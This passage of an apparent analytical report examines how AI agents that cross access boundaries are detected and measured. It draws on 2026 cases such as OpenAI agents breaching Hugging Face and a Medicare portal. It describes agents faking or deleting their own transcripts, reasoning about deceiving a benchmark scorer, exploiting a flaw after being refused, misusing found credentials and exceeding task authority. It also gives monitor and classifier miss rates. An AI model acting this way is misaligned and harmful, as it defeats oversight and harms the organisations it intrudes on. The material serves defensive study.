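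These fields come from different systems. The actor has to come from a signed token, because an agent could leave its name out of an ordinary request. The selected hotel comes from the booking software, and the request and the PDF come from the application that runs the model. To connect them, the company needs one identifier that the agent cannot change and that stays with the request through every system.

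An empty actor field is also ambiguous, since a person may have made the request, or an agent may have used the person's own token without any system marking it as an agent. A log that stores the full text of requests and tool results will collect guests' details and any passwords the agent has read, so the company has to protect the log as carefully as the database.

Shared credentials, like the one for OpenAI's package service, make the problem worse. An intruder who runs code inside a legitimate program creates a similar difficulty. The security software company Elastic notes that the resulting commands may appear to come from a legitimate service account.

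Behaviour can offer clues when the identity does not. Elastic lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as agents repeating actions that had already succeeded, following a skilled step with a malformed command, and searching for terms from a benchmark. It recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking activity. They may distinguish an agent from a careful human intruder, but they do not show who runs the agent or whether its actions fell within its task.

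OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare their findings to establish whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, because neither company could have done so from its own logs alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account, and the network name of OpenAI's package service, during its own investigation.

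### The agent's own account

The application can record an agent's tool calls, the model may write out its reasoning as it works, and a user can ask the agent afterwards what happened. The agent's answer is the weakest evidence of the three, as the PocketOS "confession" showed.

Reasoning written at the time is more useful. OpenAI found that its models were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the benchmark's scorer. It says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. Part of the problem was coverage, because before the attack OpenAI mostly monitored the reasoning of agents its staff used for coding, not agents in research tests.

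But a model that writes its reasoning openly in one case may not in another, and an agent may also try to change the record. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, the records of what they wrote and did. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got each answer, and they developed working techniques for faking tool calls. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were faked.

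OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its scorers and monitors. It also found little sign of intent to deceive human reviewers. The 7% figure and OpenAI's statement about the logs could both be correct if the agents put false tool calls in their transcripts while a separate log of real calls stayed intact. Outsiders would need both sets of records to verify this.

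In either case, a company should have the application or the receiving service write the log, and store it where the agent cannot change it. Baig and colleagues followed this principle in their hotel experiment. Even an accurate record of tool calls has gaps. If an agent writes and runs a script, the record may show one command, while the script makes hundreds of requests that appear only in other systems' logs.

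### How Hugging Face put weak signals together

Most log entries that a crossing leaves look ordinary on their own. A program on a worker machine may open a settings file, contact an unfamiliar address or check its permissions, all of which also happen in normal work. These actions become suspicious when the same worker machine does all three within an hour.

Hugging Face uses a language model to look for such combinations. Its monitoring system collects unusual events from several sources, and the model sorts likely threats from routine noise. Hugging Face says that correlating these signals revealed the July intrusion. SANS, which trains security staff, similarly says that each of the agents' early probes was too weak on its own to lead to an escalation.

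Published accounts differ on how well this worked. Vectra AI, which sells detection products, says in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* that detection worked, and it credits correlation. noze says the system lacked correlation. An account from TryHackMe, a security training site, reconciles most of this. It says the system connected the signals but did not raise the alert's severity or call the staff on duty. Hugging Face's list of repairs supports this reading, since it includes changes to make a serious alert reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

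After the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the investigation, and skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reprints long extracts from it. The investigators proceeded roughly as follows:

1. While stopping the attack, they recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside container that the agents had used as a base.
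2. They matched the commands in those logs to entries in Hugging Face's own platform logs.
3. They used a language model to decode data that the agents had split up, encrypted and compressed.
4. They grouped about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters and arranged them on a timeline.
5. They listed the credentials that the agents had touched, and separated real damage from failed attempts.

noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and that investigators found four times as many once they could reproduce the agents' encryption. A company that stopped after the plain search would have left three-quarters of the exposed secrets in use, even though its logs contained the evidence.

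The investigators first tried commercial models that run on their developers' servers. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

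Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before an incident. SANS agrees, and argues that a procedure for asking a provider for an exception is no substitute for a model the company has already tested. Hugging Face adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

The investigators counted only the actions they could recover, so the true total may exceed 17,600. SANS says the evidence contained agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malware, which an analyst or a model could mistake for part of the attack. noze observed that no independent forensic investigation had yet confirmed Hugging Face's timeline.

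Some outside evidence exists because the agents stored their material in public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes how a monitoring service found two public repositories that the agents had used. The service catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads cover about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours, so outsiders can check only about 8% of it in detail.

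### Detection rules written after the event

Elastic compared the published accounts of the attack with detection rules in its products. These rules raise an alert when a log entry or series of entries matches a pattern. Elastic argues that companies should focus on a few results that an intruder is likely to produce, whatever tools they use.

| What the agents did | Trace to look for | Where it appears |
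|---|---|---|
| Ran code on a worker through a dataset | A data-processing program starts a command shell or a downloader | Records of programs running on the machine |
| Collected credentials | A program searches environment variables or opens credential files | The same records |
| Used the credentials | A service account reads many secrets, or a cloud key appears at a new address | Cluster and cloud audit logs |
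| Sent data out | A new program contacts an unusual address, often after encoding data | Machine and network records |

Elastic advises companies to keep these rules on even when an approved coding assistant started the program. This matters for agents that overstep without an attacker directing them, because their actions come from software the company trusts. An agent that searches environment variables for a key after a failed login would leave the trace in the second row, whatever its reason.

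The mapping is plausible, but it does not test the rules. Elastic sells the products and made the comparison after Hugging Face published what happened. It does not claim complete coverage, and its replay of the attack used mock data. The mapping also does not show how often the rules would raise alerts in an ordinary week, which a company would need to know before turning them all on. The cluster and cloud rules work only if a company collects the relevant logs.

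These rules would probably all miss the agent reading Hill's bookings, because it used the booking software as usual, under the manager's account, and sent nothing to an unusual address. Detecting that crossing requires comparing the agent's action with the request.

### How accurate are classifiers that judge agents' actions?

Claude Code's auto mode makes this comparison with a classifier, a language model that reviews certain actions before the agent carries them out. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request. An ordinary permission check would have allowed it if the user had the right to assign such roles.

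Anthropic designed the classifier to see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The agent's own text is left out because it could persuade the classifier that the user had already approved an action. Tool results are left out because an outsider could have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions. Without them, however, it cannot always determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a job the user never mentioned.

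The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of real overeager actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures. In one test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable result from a stress test of auto mode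 on tasks such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The test varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
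| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |
| 253 actions in the stress test | 81% | 19.8% |

The range from 5.7% to 81% mostly reflects how different the tests were. An attempt to send secrets to an unknown address is suspicious whatever the user asked, but when someone says "clean up the old branches", the classifier has to decide which branches the request covers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own test, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Detecting most crossings in this report also requires judging what the user authorised, so the 17% and 81% figures are more relevant to them than the lower ones.

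Neither figure is precise. With 52 actions, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. The stress test used another Claude model to label most of the actions, with some human verification, and its scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. Its overall result also includes actions that the classifier never saw, because auto mode allows file edits inside a project without review. For the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. That works out at 64 of the 115 total misses, and the other 51 were actions the classifier didn't review.

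The classifier did far better than the human testers, who blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in their study. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so a developer looking after a company's live database might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

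### Why most alerts are false

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when crossings are rare. Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls in a month, and 20 of them are crossings. A classifier catches 90% of crossings and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls. The company then gets

- true alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alerts: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 18 of about 1,018 alerts (1.8%) are real. Examining the month's alerts at ten minutes each would take a person about 170 hours, and the company would still miss two crossings. With Anthropic's published rates of 17% missed and 0.4% false alarms, about 17 of 4,017 alerts would be real.

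The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

share = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of calls that are crossings, c is the share of crossings that the classifier catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. When b is very small, f matters much more than c. If the classifier in the example caught all 20 crossings, the share of real alerts would rise only from 1.8% to 2%. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in 55,000 harmless calls.

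Requiring two signals can achieve this. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates, and the company raises an alert only when both flag a call. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 16 of the 20 crossings and only one harmless call. This is why correlating weak signals, as Hugging Face did, can help. In practice the errors are seldom independent. Two detectors that read the same log may both flag an engineer's unusual but legitimate repair, and both will miss a read that the log does not record.

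False alarms are also less disruptive when the classifier blocks an action than when it alerts a person. In auto mode, the agent responds to a block by looking for another way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to a single retry. The product hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A company can therefore tolerate a higher false-alarm rate for blocking than for alerts that somebody has to investigate. But blocking has to happen before the action, so it doesn't help find crossings that have already taken place.

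### Decoy credentials

Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. False alarms should be rare, although a developer might try a decoy by mistake or a security tool might test it automatically. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls any interaction with one an unambiguous policy violation. A decoy can also work after an unnoticed theft. If an intruder copies it and tries it a month later, the alert shows the company where the intruder is connecting from.

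The chance of catching an agent depends on how many real keys surround the decoys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that picks one key at random from m real credentials and k decoys:

P(detect) = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the agent uses a decoy but no alert follows. With four real keys, one decoy and a β of 5%, the chance is 19%. With four decoys it is 47.5%. An agent that tries several keys is easier to catch. If it tries two of the five keys in the first case, the chance of using the decoy doubles to 40%, before allowing for failed alerts.

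Agents rarely choose at random, though. An agent that needs to reach Railway will look for a key with Railway's name on it, and a decoy labelled as an old email password will not attract it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* notes that the detection rate can fall sharply when such cues identify the real key. A decoy therefore has to look useful for the agent's likely task. The more useful it looks, the more likely a developer is to use it by mistake.

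Intruders can also recognise poorly made decoys. Real keys usually come with names and settings that reflect how a company works, while decoys made from a template tend to have generic ones. *PHANTOM* warns that intruders can tune automated scanners to detect these differences. The generator in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* learns which characters tend to follow one another in real keys of each format, and adds random noise to what it has learned. The noise limits how much the generator can reveal about the real keys, but it does not guarantee that the decoys will pass as real.

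SANS argues that agents cannot easily distinguish real credentials from decoys, and recommends planting fake accounts, keys and systems widely. The July attack offers some support for this. The agent that found the 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens checked what they could do before sharing them. A decoy among them would probably have raised an alert during that check, before the agents ran any code on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI now plans to add such tripwires to its research systems.

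A decoy triggers an alert only when someone uses it. An agent that reads a whole configuration file will send the decoy to the model's provider along with the real passwords, and this will not trigger an alert unless the company also searches outgoing text for the decoy. Decoys cannot detect the read of Hill's bookings, because the agent used the access that the manager's own software had given it.

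## Who notices a crossing, how late, and how many are known?

When outside agents entered an organisation's systems in 2026, the organisation often didn't know until the company running the agents reported it. Companies learned of problems with their own agents or suppliers in other ways, such as through missing data or a customer's complaint.

| Case | Crossing | First signal | Recognition | Notice to those affected | Who noticed |
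|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | From late May 2026, with administrator access from 26 June | Late May, when staff saw agents on the internet | 5 July | None needed, since OpenAI ran the service | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Its own monitoring, during the attack | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI found that its agents were responsible |
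| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | None that anyone acted on | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI |
| Indian organisations | Dates not published | None that they noticed | During AI developers' internal reviews | The developers told the government by 15 October | The developers |
| Asana | Probably from 1 May 2025 | 4 June | 4 June | 16 June | Asana |
| Sage | January 2025 | A customer's report | After that report | Date not published | A customer |
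| PocketOS | 24 April 2026 | The data disappeared | By 25 April | By 25 April | PocketOS |

The deletion at PocketOS was obvious because car rental businesses had lost their bookings. An unauthorized read changes nothing the owner would notice, so it can stay hidden for months.

### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

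After the package service failed on 4 July, responders found the agents' administrator access and removed it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance, about six weeks after the internal team had seen it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

The agents had also used strangers' tokens to enter Hugging Face accounts before the July intrusion. One did so on 13 May, and others used exposed tokens to create a repository there on 26 May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face detected an attack. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

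Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June signals as missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. An earlier response might not have been enough, since the agents found another flaw within days of the July repair. To prevent the intrusion, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests stopped until it understood what the agents were doing.

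The decision to continue on 27 June is easier to understand because the test's agents were supposed to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the job. A company could make the same mistake when an alert comes from a coding agent it has approved. Someone may trace the alert to the agent and close the case without asking whether the agent should have been doing what triggered it.

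OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research staff to pause an agent's activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June test, because the alert was genuine. It will also interrupt a lot of harmless work if most alerts are false, so it is practical only for the most serious alerts.

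Monitoring tools can also become targets. Axios reports that the 956 secrets agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for its security monitoring tool. That tool still raised the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

### Victims who heard from the operator

When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at Black Hat.

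Three or four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials it had found. According to Willison, OpenAI realised from the reply that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

The Medicare case took much longer. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, gives researchers aggregated data. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. The portal blocked its access to some information, and the agent used a flaw to get into the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent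 had reached patients' records or any credentials.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at least 29 days after that, and 83 days after the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

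OpenAI sent the notice at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They began to verify the flaw on Monday, 14 September, and confirmed it the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the first email.

The portal refused the agent's requests before the agent got in, so there may have been signs to detect that day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

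Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says OpenAI discovered the Medicare crossing in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not noticed that unrelated attack, the crossing might still be unknown.

In India, none of the affected organisations noticed that agents had entered their systems. The Indian Express reports that AI developers found all the cases in internal reviews and disclosed them to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. A senior official said the agents' models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims. In one case, agents using an American company's research data reached systems at an IT firm in Noida that had done work for that company. In another, agents found an organisation's passwords stored as plain text.

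The official said the damage was limited because the developers alerted the government in time. That claim is hard to assess without the dates of the crossings. CERT-In's advisory of 15 October says the agents accessed business records, including personal data and confidential material. Developers who review old sessions can find such access only after it has happened.

### Who has to tell the victim?

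Many notification laws place the main duty on whoever holds the data. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier that processes the data for that organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay. In India, CERT-In's 2022 directions require companies to report certain cyber incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing about them.

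These rules fit a case like Asana's, where a supplier exposed its customers' data. They work less well when the agent's operator has no relationship with the victim. The victim's time limit starts only when it learns of the breach, and the party that knows about the crossing may have no duty to tell the victim. An operator that keeps copies of personal data may have some duties of its own, but the Medicare agent apparently reached no personal data.

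A contract may not help either. The Noida firm had worked for the American company, which supplied data for the research, but it may not have had any agreement with the developer whose agents entered its systems. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but customers' contracts are seldom written to cover attacks by the customer's software on the supplier.

According to The Next Web, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The victim may still not be told. The Next Web also points out that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part, so the duty may apply to part of the incident.

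CERT-In has issued cybersecurity guidelines for both foreign and Indian technology providers, including software vendors and cloud companies, but it says the disclosures about agents were voluntary.

Before the Medicare incident, Services Australia could not compel other organisations to tell it about breaches involving credentials it had issued, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* (December 2025). The federal auditor recommended arrangements for timely notice of breaches involving Medicare numbers and similar identifiers. Even a law requiring such notice would probably not have covered an agent that reached only aggregate statistics and program files.

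A government review after the incident led to plans for a broader reporting duty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news report, says that the agent broke no current law. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of AI-related breaches within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. The government had not yet said what the deadline would be.

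A short deadline would mean reporting before all the facts are known. In both of the well-documented cases, the victim was best placed to establish those facts. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal about a day after it started checking. OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face only because it asked about the credentials before finishing its investigation. An early, incomplete notice would therefore be more useful than a complete one a month later.

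The main objection to requiring notice is that developers would send many notices about harmless activity, and agencies that check a mailbox once a day could not keep up. A law could limit this by requiring notice only when an agent has got past a refusal, used someone else's credential or read non-public data. It could also require organisations to name a contact who receives urgent notices at any hour.

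Government agencies can also be slow to report breaches. Services Australia took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of the 165 breaches it reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because a late report to a regulator does not leave another organisation's server open.

### How many crossings are known?

The largest published count comes from Cyera, a data security company. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, research, the security press and practitioners' reports. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 cases relevant to enterprises, and found that in 188 of these an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved.

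These 188 cases are not a count of boundary crossings, because they include robotaxis that stranded their passengers and exclude intrusions directed by criminals. The categories closest to this report's definition are poor access control or bypassed safeguards, with 59 cases, and exposure of data or secrets, with 22. Even these include cases where an agent may not have crossed a boundary. In one exposure case, involving a chatbot operated by Sears, the problem was a publicly accessible database or interface.

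The counts are also inconsistent. The two categories above and the third, real-world damage (137 cases), total 218 instead of 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the researchers don't say so. The text lists 65 deletions of data or code and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. These discrepancies make the exact shares unreliable but don't undermine the finding that many harmful incidents involved no attacker.

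The only evidence for some cases is a single user's bug report. In one such report, Claude Code was asked to close one cryptocurrency position and moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency into another of the user's trading accounts. If the report is accurate, the agent clearly exceeded its task authority, but the case involved one person's wallet, not a company's production system. Records can also be wrong, as the OECD entry on Meta's March incident was.

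Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting coding agents work unattended. It could also reflect more people using agents or more interest in reporting agents' mistakes. If the number of sessions grew as fast as the number of reports, the risk per session would not have changed.

Cyera sells data protection, and the researchers recommend controls of that kind. They acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic incidents, so cases that leave no trace are almost certainly undercounted.

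Surveys can include incidents that never became public. In a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity and access management software, 39% of respondents reported that agents had reached unauthorised systems. Respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Aembit were instead asked about excess access, which makes a crossing possible but does not show that one occurred.

The SailPoint figure also says little about the risk in one session. Suppose 39% of companies have had at least one crossing, every company runs n sessions, and each session has the same independent chance p of a crossing. Then

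1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.39.

The same survey result fits a p of about 1 in 2,000 if each company ran 1,000 sessions, or about 1 in 200,000 if each ran 100,000.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

To work out how often agents cross boundaries, researchers would need the number of crossings and the number of sessions in which they could have happened. Published counts are several steps away from this:

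published cases = sessions × crossings per session × share noticed × share published.

Nobody publishes the total number of sessions, and the share of crossings that people notice and the share of those that they publish are unknown. If people noticed one crossing in ten and published one in ten of those, 188 published cases would imply 18,800 crossings. If they noticed half and published a quarter of those, the total would be about 1,500. Both sets of shares are invented, but neither is obviously unreasonable.

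The result also depends on what counts as one case. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, about 700 participating agents, or some 17,600 actions. The Medicare case is a single entry in AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, but documents tabled in parliament indicate that the same agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Australia's deputy prime minister had earlier described the agent's contact with that institute and two other bodies as "entirely normal". A study of how often agents try to cross boundaries would have to include the failed attempt, even though a count of successful crossings would leave it out.

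Developers can better calculate a rate because they have records of their own agents' sessions. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By late September, the company had disclosed the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and, according to ITPro, six other instances of misaligned behaviour. Dividing eight by several billion could make such behaviour look rarer than it is, because eight counts only disclosed instances and many of the runs may have had no access to outside systems.

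Voluntary disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies, because a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. A ranking based on published incidents could therefore discourage reviews like those that uncovered the Australian and Indian cases.

These reviews can also help estimate how many crossings victims miss, because a developer can search its records whether or not anyone has complained. In the Medicare case and all the Indian ones, the victims had noticed nothing. These cases probably overstate how often victims miss crossings, since the crossings victims notice, like the one at Hugging Face, tend to become public before a review finds them.

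Developers could provide a much better estimate by publishing four numbers from each review: how many sessions gave an agent access to live outside systems, how many sessions they checked, how many crossings they confirmed under a stated definition, and how many of those crossings the victims had already detected. Companies that run their own agents could do the same for sessions with access to real credentials.

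## How is blast radius worked out, and what can it establish?

A company that discovers a crossing has to decide whose data to treat as exposed and which keys to replace, usually before it has finished reading the logs. It can start with the blast radius, everything the misused identity could reach, directly or through other credentials it could obtain. This is an outer limit on the damage, and the actual damage may be much smaller.

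### Following one key to the next

Investigators can draw a company's systems as a graph. Its points, called nodes, are identities, credentials, and resources such as files and databases. An arrow, called an edge, from one node to another means that the first gives access to the second. For example, a key lets its holder act as a service account, the account may read a folder, and the folder contains another key. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents' interactions, describes work that defines the impact of an action as all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph.

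Let R₀ be the set of nodes the agent held at the start. Each round adds whatever those nodes lead to:

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {v : an edge runs to v from a node in Rᵢ}

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new, and the final set, R, is the blast radius. In practice, the investigators do the following:

1. They list what the agent held when the crossing began, including its own identity and every credential in its context or in files it could open.
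2. They look up what each of these permitted at that time, in the settings of the service that accepts it.
3. They add the resources that those permissions open.
4. They search those resources for more credentials, and for services that issue credentials or act on a caller's behalf.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for everything new, until a round adds nothing.

The formula for the tenants a hotel manager's agent could reach is a single round of this calculation, because it counts the tenants' rows but not any keys stored in them.

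*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that an agent's blast radius depends on its effective capabilities, which include its credentials, network routes, tools and other services that will act for it. A warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of these. The guide cites a case in which one credential worked for both a database and its backups, so an agent that could delete the data could also delete the copies. Investigators should therefore work out separately what an agent could read, change and delete.

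A permission graph that covers agents also needs a kind of edge that older graphs often leave out. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, an edge can mean that one party may influence another, not only that it may access it. GitGuardian describes a July 2026 case in which researchers at Noma Labs wrote an issue in a public repository, and GitHub's agent responded by fetching a file from a private repository and posting it as a public comment. The researchers never had credentials for the private repository, so a graph that starts only from people with credentials would have shown it as out of their reach. Adding an edge from "anyone who can write an issue" to the agent would have shown that they could reach it.

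Some edges require two nodes at once. To reach Hugging Face's source code, the July agents needed one key for its private network and another for the code. A calculation that treats either key as enough overstates what an intruder with only one key can do.

### Reachable, touched and logged

The reachable set R is only one of three sets that investigators need. Let T be the resources the agent did touch, and L the resources that the logs show it touching. Ideally, each fits inside the next:

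L ⊆ T ⊆ R

| Relation | When it holds | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| L ⊆ T: everything in the logged set was a real access by the agent | Every log entry is genuine, successful and correctly attributed | Another program that uses the same account, a faked entry, or a failed request that someone counts as an access |
| T ⊆ R: the agent touched nothing outside the calculated radius | The graph includes every credential, permission and flaw that existed at the time | A key nobody found, a permission that somebody has since removed, or a flaw that bypasses permissions |

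Public accounts often mix up these sets. *Every credential was a read* (2026), from the security vendor Delinea, calls the blast radius of the Hugging Face intrusion "narrow", partly because the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. That describes T, but according to the same article, the agents held a credential with administrator rights on every cluster that accepted it, so R was very wide.

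Counts can be just as misleading. noze writes that the agents reached 181 devices enrolled in Hugging Face's private network, but Delinea describes 181 enrolments of devices the agents controlled. If Delinea is right, the number measures how often the agents joined the network, not how many of Hugging Face's machines they reached.

### An example with 40 storage buckets

Suppose the company that makes the hotel booking software runs a coding agent with a repository token. The token lets the agent read the company's code, including one file that contains a cloud key. The key gives read access to 40 storage buckets, each holding one hotel's guest documents. The agent uses the key without authority. The company finds no other credentials in the repository or the buckets, so the blast radius calculation stops at the buckets.

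The company had turned on read logging for 30 of the buckets. The logs show that the agent read two of them.

| Buckets | Number | Did the agent read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged, with reads | 2 | Yes |
| Logged, without reads | 28 | No, if the logs are intact |
| Not logged | 10 | Unknown |

If M is the set of resources with working logs, the number of touched resources lies in this range:

|L| ≤ |T| ≤ |L| + |R ∖ M|

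Here R ∖ M is the set of reachable resources without logs. The agent therefore read between 2 and 2 + 10 = 12 buckets. The company knows that two hotels' documents were exposed and has good evidence that 28 hotels' documents were not. It cannot tell the other ten hotels whether their documents were exposed.

Seven is not necessarily the most likely number in this range, because an agent that opened every bucket in one folder might have read all ten unlogged buckets or none. Other records may help, such as the cloud provider's bill, if the provider charges for data leaving each bucket.

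The lower limit also depends on whether the agent made the two reads. If a nightly backup program uses the same key and the log doesn't distinguish it from the agent, the program might have made both. The range would then be 0 to 12 while the company is unsure, and 0 to 10 if the program did make both.

### One more key

A month later, somebody finds a second cloud key in one of the 40 buckets. The key gives read access to 20 more buckets in an archive that has no read logging. The reachable set grows from 40 to 60, but the effect on the touched set depends on where the key was stored.

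| Where the second key was | Reachable buckets | Buckets the agent may have read |
|---|---|---|
| There was no second key | 40 | 2 to 12 |
| In a logged bucket without reads | 60 | 2 to 12 |
| In an unlogged bucket | 60 | 2 to 32 |
| In a bucket that the agent read | 60 | 2 to 32 |

If the key was in a bucket that nobody opened, the agent couldn't have taken it from there, so the archive is probably safe. If it was in an unlogged bucket, the agent may have taken it and read the whole archive. If it was in one of the two buckets with logged reads, the company can check whether the log records which files were opened. If the log showed that the agent opened only an invoice, the upper limit would go back to 12.

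Until somebody finds the second key, the company will report an upper limit of 12 with no sign that it may be wrong. This is because the calculation ends normally once it has followed every known edge, even if the search for keys was poor.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a graph

Delinea breaks the July intrusion into twelve steps and reconstructs how each credential led to another. Its main steps make a graph that a company could have drawn in advance:

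| What the agents had | What it gave them |
|---|---|
| A worker's environment variables | Cloud keys and the password to an internal database |
| The cloud identity of the machine under the worker | Access to the cluster as that machine, and 24-hour tokens for more powerful service accounts |
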